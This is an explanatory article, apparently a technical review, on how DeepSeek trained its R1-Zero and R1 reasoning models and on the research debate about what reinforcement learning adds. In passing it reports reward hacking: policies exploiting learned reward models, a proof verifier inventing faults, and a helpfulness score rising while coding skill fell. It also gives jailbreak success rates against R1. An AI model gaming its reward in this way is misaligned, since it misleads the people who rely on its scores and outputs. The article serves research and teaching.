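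DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had successfully used tree search to find proofs. Lean can confirm each step of a formal proof and show what remains to be proved, which gives the search reliable information that ordinary prose lacks. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't prove either approach incapable of producing good reasoning models.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most requests to an assistant have no reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* calls reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge, because it is hard to construct a dependable reward for tasks like writing. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for helpfulness and safety but used them only briefly because of reward hacking.

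One partial solution is to have a language model compare the answer with a reference. DeepSeek found this about as resistant to gaming as a fixed rule when the expected answer is a phrase or a sentence. The model can accept correct answers that a simple matching program would reject for their wording, but this method doesn't help with essays.

DeepSeek also used a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions by voting over several assessments. On RewardBench, which tests how well models pick the better of two answers, V3's accuracy was 87.0%, or 89.6% with six votes, compared with 88.7% for the best Claude model tested. DeepSeek attributes the approach, which it adapted, to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers by a written set of principles.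 Voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones, and a model that judges its own answers is likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

In April 2025 DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that first writes principles suited to the question and then applies them. They trained it with a rule that rewarded it when its scores agreed with known preferences. By V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek was giving its generative reward model a separate list of criteria for each general question.

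*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls rewards of this kind semi-verifiable. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight $w_j$, a language model decides whether the answer meets it ($v_j = 1$) or not ($v_j = 0$), and the reward is based on the weighted sum:

$$\sum_j w_j v_j$$

For a question about chest pain, a list might give 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends the dangerous dose scores 1. The paper concludes that training tolerates a fair number of wrong verdicts, but it does not determine which kinds of error do harm. A policy can learn to exploit an error that always goes the same way, so this tolerance does not rule out reward hacking.

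DeepSeek's newer models depend even more on rewards made for particular tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, with reward models tailored to what counts as success in each. It then trains a single model to imitate them all.

### Checking proofs with a learned verifier

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training but later built its most elaborate reward for them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) was motivated by two faults in final-answer rewards: a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and many problems require a proof, which has no final answer to check. Formal languages such as Lean avoid both faults, but the team wanted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

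They collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof received 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. With these grades they trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then assign a score. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

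$$1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as it follows the required format. This reward had a loophole. The verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults that were not there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

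The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. That score depends on how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it lists are real. If the written self-assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
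|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for reporting that its proof failed than for denying it, but much less than for fixing the proof. Without such training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues had it examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no faults in any report, the proof received 1. This procedure completely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training.

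DeepSeek thus returned to the learned reward models it had rejected for R1-Zero. Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a verifier on graded solutions, and Christiano and colleagues had retrained a reward model on the policy's new output, so DeepSeek adapted both methods from published work. The meta-verifier has no obvious published precedent at this scale.

Some of the evidence for the method is circular, because DeepSeek used its own verifier to grade the comparison with OpenAI and Google models on 91 in-house problems. The competition results are more convincing, because human experts graded them. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. To get these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64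 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect heavy verification at test time as well as in training.

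## R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using GRPO with rule-based rewards and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had only learned to continue text. Training produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but researchers still disagree about how much of that ability the training created and how much the base model already had.

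### The training run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. Because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, DeepSeek placed every question in a template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through the problem and then gives the answer, with markers around each part. The template contains no advice on how to think, such as a reminder to check the result. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team wanted to see how the model's reasoning would develop without such advice.

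One round of training went as follows:

1. The program drew 512 questions and put them into the template.
2. The policy wrote 16 answers to each, 8,192 in total. It sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
3. Fixed rules scored the answers, and GRPO converted the scores into advantages within each group of 16.
4. The program shuffled the answers and split them into 16 batches of 512, or 32 questions' worth each. The optimizer took one step on each batch.

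DeepSeek ran about 650 of these rounds, or 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the current policy became the new reference model for the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.001. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit to 65,536. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so the old limit had probably been cutting off many answers.

The run used 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, a little over one GPU-minute per answer. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier experiments. The run took about 4% as much GPU time as DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3, roughly twice the share that reinforcement learning took for InstructGPT.

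### Results

Average single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many samples raised accuracy to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. (The paper's training curve uses 16 samples for this, while its evaluation appendix gives 64.) On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

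These figures come from the revised paper. The first version, from January 2025, gives 71.0% instead of 77.9% for AIME, and 73.3% instead of 75.8% for GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. The majority-vote result and the scores on several other benchmarks are the same in both versions. The January version's training curves end at around 8,000 steps, before the limit on answer length increased, so its lower figures may describe an earlier stage of the run.

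DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, has the same base model but went through conventional post-training. Comparing the two gives an idea of what R1-Zero gained and lost:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1444 |
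| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

The CNMO result is the best evidence that the model had not memorized the tests. V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, after AIME 2024 took place, so it could include the AIME problems. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, but admits that this would miss a paraphrase. The 2024 CNMO took place after the cutoff, and R1-Zero did even better on it than on AIME. The model's AIME score of only 15.6% at the start of the run also suggests that it had not memorized the solutions, since they would have helped it then too.

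### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though the reward did not directly favor length. DeepSeek attributes this to the model learning to think for longer, but GRPO's length bias may account for part of it.

To track how the reasoning changed, three experts at DeepSeek listed ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Part of that increase must come from the answers getting longer, and the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument.

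The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and treats it as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But the increase came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. A higher limit leaves room for more second attempts, so it may partly explain why the increase was so sudden.

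The name comes from an answer that an intermediate version of the model gave to this problem: for $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squared both sides twice and arrived at a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. In the excerpt that DeepSeek printed, the new attempt begins by squaring both sides again, just like the old one. The equation it had reached was correct and does lead to the answer, since it factors as

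$$(x^2 - x - a)(x^2 + x + 1 - a) = 0$$

Only one root satisfies the original equation, $x = (\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$. The example therefore shows that the model interrupted itself and started again, but not that it had found a mistake or that the restart helped.

### What went wrong

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and its reasoning was hard to read. The rules checked only the final answer and the markers, so nothing in training discouraged either problem. After the reasoning, the model typically gave the user only the result, without an explanation. It also followed instructions less well than V3-Base, scoring 46.6% on IF-Eval compared with V3-Base's 58.6%. These faults made it unsuitable as a product, and DeepSeek built the R1 pipeline largely to correct them.

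The method also failed on DeepSeek's smaller models. The team first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of using the extra length. Useful gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek advises others to use large models when testing reinforcement learning without fine-tuning.

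Size is probably not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics, for 27 hours on eight GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%. DeepSeek later reported gains on an older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. By contrast, Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model from Meta, barely improved until Liu and colleagues pre-trained it further on mathematical text. A small model can evidently benefit if it already solves enough of the training problems to give GRPO some correct answers to learn from.

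### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

In the InstructGPT recipe, the model learns to imitate human-written answers before reinforcement learning begins. This turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and makes it more likely that some of the sampled answers will deserve a reward. R1-Zero instead relied on the template and the format reward to get the model to answer questions, and on pre-training to make some answers good enough to reward. Liu and colleagues found that, of all the base models they tested, V3-Base without a template was the least likely to answer a question, and that DeepSeek's template made it answer more often.

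DeepSeek left imitation out of R1-Zero's training partly to save the labour of writing examples, but also because it hypothesised that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration" and that a model free of them might find strategies no human example contains. People who write up a solution usually omit their false starts and checks, so a model that learns to copy such solutions learns how to present an answer and may never try the detours that lead to one.

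R1-Zero's success is consistent with this hypothesis but does not test it, because DeepSeek did not publish an otherwise identical run that started with fine-tuning. The closest comparison is with an intermediate version of R1, which was fine-tuned on a few thousand reasoning examples before its own reinforcement learning. It did worse than R1-Zero in mathematics (74.0% on AIME and 73.9% on CNMO) but better in programming (a Codeforces rating of 1687 against 1444). These results do not clearly show whether examples help or hinder, because they are mixed and because the intermediate version's reward also included a term for keeping to one language. The two runs may also have differed in length.

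Skipping supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had a partial precedent. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO on a pre-trained GPT-2 that had not first imitated human summaries, but they trained it against human preferences, on short texts. Nobody has pointed to an earlier published run that produced long reasoning in a large base model by rewarding final answers alone, so skipping the step in this setting counts as new. The evidence that it can work is strong, because DeepSeek released the trained model, and Hu and colleagues got similar results with a different base model, their own questions and PPO.

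### Kimi k1.5

On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 and published a technical report on it. Moonshot had arrived at much of the same design, with no value model, process rewards or tree search. For each question, it sampled several answers and subtracted their mean reward from each one's reward, as GRPO does, but it did not divide by the standard deviation. Instead of clipping, it penalized the squared change in an answer's log-probability since the last round.

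Moonshot's argument against a value model differed from DeepSeek's. Suppose a language model makes a mistake partway through a solution, notices it and recovers. A good value model would predict a lower reward after the mistake, and training would make that step less likely. But making the mistake and recovering is useful practice in spotting and correcting errors, so Moonshot preferred to reward the whole solution if it reached the right answer.

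| | R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | pre-training only | fine-tuning, including on a small set of long solutions |
| Mathematics reward | matching by rule | a reward model that reasons about whether the answer matches the reference |
| Longest text in training | 65,536 tokens per answer | context of 128,000 tokens |
| Answer length | no explicit term in the reward | a penalty that favours shorter correct answers |
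| AIME 2024, single try | 77.9% (71.0% in the January version) | 77.5% |
| Model weights | public | not public |

Moonshot deliberately included planning, reflection and the exploration of alternatives in its fine-tuning examples. It thus taught by demonstration the habits that DeepSeek hoped would appear unprompted, and its model reached about the same AIME score. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of fine-tuning, but it suggests that R1-Zero's method is one of several that work. The coincidence also suggests that by late 2024 a capable team could work out the main design from what others had published or hinted at.

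### Counting what the base model can solve

*DeepSeek-R1* presents R1-Zero as evidence that reinforcement learning lets a model develop advanced reasoning on its own. DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*, suggested a more modest conclusion, because GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote but not pass@k (at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts). That experiment covered only one fine-tuned model, two benchmarks and short answers, so it left open whether longer training from a base model would give the same result.

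*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, across a wide range of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models easily beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

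A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2%. Training shifts the model toward approaches that work on the first problem, raising its success rate there to 90%. But in the process the model loses the rare approach that solved the second problem, and its success rate on that problem falls to zero.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
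|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw both effects in their own training run. As training went on, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. For two AIME problems, the answers closely resembled those the base model was already most likely to write. They concluded that training had only made the model better at choosing among the ways of reasoning it already had. PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms gave almost the same results, which is further evidence that the choice of algorithm matters little.

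A model could score well at a high $k$ by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one 12% of the time in 128 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading solutions to the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Together, these results are fairly good evidence against luck, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

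Xumeng Wen and colleagues disagreed later in 2025. They had a language model check the reasoning behind each correct answer to recent AIME problems and counted only the answers whose reasoning it accepted. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model even at 1,024 attempts. Their check covers far more answers than anyone could read, but it depends on another model's judgment.

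A more important limitation for R1-Zero is that most of the models Yue and colleagues tested had trained for much less time, often on a few thousand or tens of thousands of fairly easy questions. In May 2025 researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks and periodically replaced the reference model, as DeepSeek had done. They reported higher pass@k even at large $k$, with the clearest gains on tasks where the starting model had been weak. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger runs would eventually overtake the base model.

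The pass@k argument also has little bearing on usefulness. Producing a correct solution in most attempts rather than one in a hundred is a large practical gain, even if the base model could in principle have found it. Someone who needs the answer cannot pick out the one correct solution among 256 without a way to check them, and a majority vote discards rare correct answers. For GPT-4o, taking the most common of 64 answers raised AIME accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

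### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Later research has weakened the "aha moment" more than any other part of DeepSeek's account. Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's template, before any reinforcement learning, and found a fair amount of self-reflection. One of the base model's answers included "Aha! I can use this", and another was interrupted by a comment that it was overthinking. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Other replications have shown that the behaviour does not depend on the wording. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that a model Xie and colleagues trained in the R1 style learned to correct itself in complex ways without ever producing an "aha".

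DeepSeek's appendix supports this reading better than the main text does. According to the appendix, V3-Base's training data included a large amount of mathematics and code, with many worked-out chains of reasoning. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested in 2025 whether such prior habits matter. They trained two base models of 3 billion parameters, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had already checked its results and backed out of dead ends before training, while Llama had rarely done either. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed these habits, it learned about as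 well as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked too if they showed the same habits. Imitation can therefore make exploration possible for a model that lacks these habits. DeepSeek's worry that imitation restricts exploration may hold only for a base model as well prepared as V3-Base.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. Open-Reasoner-Zero's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other typical openings, such as "hmm" or "hold on", did not replace it.

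In the open OLMo-3 model, "wait" was rare after the main part of pre-training, at 0.04 uses per thousand tokens. The rate rose to about 4 during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses selected data, here including reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then increased it to nearly 13. Kou and colleagues also gave the model partial solutions, half of them with an error planted in the last step. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was more likely to write a word like "wait" after an error, but also when there was no error.

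V3-Base already used the word occasionally, which is consistent with R1-Zero inheriting the habit and training making it more frequent. But the findings also count against treating reflective words as a measure of reasoning, because most of the 18 models became far better at mathematics without them. Part of that improvement is less impressive than it looks, since an unfamiliar template can make a base model seem incapable. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH500 with no template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Training that starts from the lower score first has to recover the performance lost to the template.

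### Rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not favor correct answers. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points, but rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards or got worse.

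Random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad answers are equally likely to receive a positive advantage. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping. Because clipping restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, even random updates gradually favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which works well for it. During training, the share of its answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%. When the researchers turned clipping off, the gain from random rewards disappeared.

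The study is a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen models, which make up much of the public evidence on R1-Zero's method. When such a model improves, training may have brought out a useful habit even if the model learned nothing from the reward. The study is weaker evidence about R1-Zero itself, which was trained from a different model, V3-Base, and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over millions of answers, far more than random rewards have produced.

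### When training extends the base model's range

All these studies are limited because nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pre-trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO and tested the models on problems of up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

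On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved single-try accuracy but left pass@128 unchanged, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the training questions. Training on questions with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems of that length and longer. Training only on questions that pre-training had covered, or on questions far too hard for the model, gave no such gain.

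Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had studied different parts of the same range. Reinforcement learning extends what a model can do if pre-training left room for improvement and the questions lie at the "edge of competence". Difficulty matters in a similar way when models train on real mathematics problems. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, Qwen models nearly always improved more when the training set grew to include harder problems that they still solved at least once in eight attempts.

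Pre-training also limited what reinforcement learning could do in the controlled experiment. Reinforcement learning could transfer an arithmetic skill to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, only if at least about 1% of the pre-training data had come from that setting, and it failed with 0.1%. A mid-training stage on problems near the edge of the model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same amount of computation.

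The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the base model lacked, in that the trained model chained familiar operations into longer solutions than the base model had managed. It does not show a model inventing a new operation, and a 100-million-parameter model trained on only one kind of puzzle may not behave like a 671-billion-parameter model trained on much of the web. Still, the experiment's conditions match what DeepSeek reported. V3-Base solved some competition problems but not most, and the run used tens of thousands of difficult questions. DeepSeek's smaller models could not solve enough of these questions and did not improve.

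R1-Zero and V3-Base are both public, so anyone with enough hardware could test R1-Zero directly by sampling hundreds of long answers per problem from each model. AIME 2024 would be a poor choice because the finished R1 model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Even if the base model could solve a wider range of problems, it could beat R1 by at most three.

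## The R1 pipeline and what it shares with InstructGPT

DeepSeek designed R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability but correct its mixed languages, missing explanations and poor instruction-following. R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas InstructGPT went through one.

| Stage of R1 | Data and reward | Closest part of InstructGPT | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
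| Cold start (fine-tuning) | several thousand R1-Zero solutions, rewritten to be readable | fine-tuning on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | adapted |
| Reasoning stage (reinforcement learning) | GRPO with rule-based rewards and a reward for keeping to one language | none | adapted |
| Large fine-tuning | about 800,000 samples, most of them from rejection sampling | none | adapted |
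| Final stage (reinforcement learning) | GRPO with rules for reasoning and reward models for other requests | reward model fitted to human rankings, then PPO | adapted |

According to the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, both rounds of fine-tuning for R1 start from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero. R1-Zero was used only to generate text for the cold start, and the model from the reasoning stage was used only to generate text for the large fine-tuning. STaR had also fine-tuned the original base model in each round, using text generated by the previous round's model.

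### The cold start

DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their rewrites as examples, and annotators checked the results. V3 translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. It also wrote a full solution to follow the reasoning, because R1-Zero usually gave only the final answer.

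DeepSeek says it added this stage mainly for product reasons. Users find reasoning more engaging in the first person, and R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's musing tone is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

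People wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, whereas for R1 they edited and checked text from a model that had learned to reason without demonstrations. Nobody has pointed to an earlier published case of this at a similar scale, so the source of R1's demonstrations counts as new, although fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is not new.

### A reward for keeping to one language

The reasoning stage used GRPO much as R1-Zero's training had, but DeepSeek added a language reward to the total:

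$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If a question is in English and 900 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are English, the answer gets a language reward of 0.9. GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences in this reward. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and well formatted, but eight have a language score of 1.00 and eight have 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. Once the model solves a question reliably, the language reward provides the training signal for that question.

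DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language mixing got steadily worse during training without the reward. The model trained with it kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer text they can read.

### Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples

DeepSeek next used the model from the reasoning stage to generate training data. The model produced several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. V3 judged some of the answers by comparing them with a reference, so the set could include questions that a simple rule cannot grade. DeepSeek also removed solutions whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This process produced about 600,000 samples.

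Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. For some of these tasks, V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but not for messages like "hello".

| Field | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
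| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

General tasks make up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens, so the overwhelming majority of the tokens come from mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek argues that the pipeline needs fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning needs only good examples and can work where rewards are unreliable, as in creative writing. The InstructGPT recipe had no further fine-tuning between its demonstrations and its reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning method comes from STaR and other work on rejection sampling, and DeepSeek adapted it by having a model already trained with reinforcement learning write the solutions.

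### V3 in place of human judges

The final stage brought back the learned reward model. To train it, DeepSeek had V3 compare answers, a task OpenAI's contractors had done for InstructGPT. For each pair, V3 wrote its own answer to the request, then compared the two candidates with it and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times, randomising the order of the candidates because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. It averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

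DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model, with the same architecture as R1, on the resulting 66,000 pairs. It scores only the final answer, to interfere with R1's reasoning as little as possible.

The best-known precedent is Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Like DeepSeek, Anthropic trained a reward model on an AI's choices between pairs of answers. Anthropic used AI judgments for harmlessness and kept human judgments for helpfulness, whereas DeepSeek used AI judgments for helpfulness. The technique is otherwise much the same, and it counts as adapted.

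One obvious attraction of AI judgments is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI one under a cent. At those prices, 66,000 human comparisons would have cost at least $66,000, and four AI verdicts on each pair less than $2,700, not counting the pairs DeepSeek judged and discarded. But Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy with little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased, and a policy can exploit a consistent bias.

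For safety, DeepSeek trained another reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and the matching model scores the response. InstructGPT had one reward model, and its labelers had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single ranking.

This safety training does not seem to have made R1 robust. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the original test questions, compared with 17.6% for V3. When jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) disguised the questions, the figures were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek's filter cut R1's rates to 8.5% on the original questions and 4.3% on the disguised ones, but people who download the model do not get the filter. DeepSeek advises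 them to add comparable controls.

### Why preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the policy trained only on reasoning questions for the first 1,300. DeepSeek added general requests and the two reward models for the last 400, because longer training on preference rewards led to reward hacking. In the paper's example, a run's helpfulness score kept rising while its performance on Codeforces fell.

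The decline in R1's programming ability is an example of the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on requests that needed no reasoning, and the model did not evaluate the chain of thought, so its scores did not reveal the decline.

If the batch size stayed at 512 answers, those 400 steps used about 205,000 answers, including answers to reasoning questions, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000. By this estimate, training against preferences had not grown since 2022, while training on rule-based rewards had.

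DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 for this stage because the model otherwise wrote incoherent text. A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer.

### What each stage bought

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, and a GPT-4 model judges the answers.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After reasoning stage | After large fine-tuning | R1 |
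|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
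| ArenaHard | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

DeepSeek describes the drop on AIME after the cold start as a partial loss of reasoning ability and attributes it to the small dataset. That description is slightly odd, since the cold-start model had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Training on a few thousand examples raised the score by more than 40 percentage points from V3-Base's 15.6%, though some of that gain must come from learning to answer in the expected format.

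The reasoning stage then added 15 points on AIME but did little for open-ended requests. The large fine-tuning produced a model that scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the model that generated its reasoning data. This is plausible because DeepSeek had discarded the wrong solutions. The large improvement in code editing on Aider-Polyglot is probably due in large part to the software engineering examples in the same fine-tuning data.

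Preference training had its clearest effect in the final stage, where AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. AIME rose by 1.7 points, equivalent to half a problem. DeepSeek calls the improvements in mathematics and code marginal, yet the Codeforces rating rose by 283, more than in any other stage. The 1,300 steps of pure reasoning training could account for that increase.

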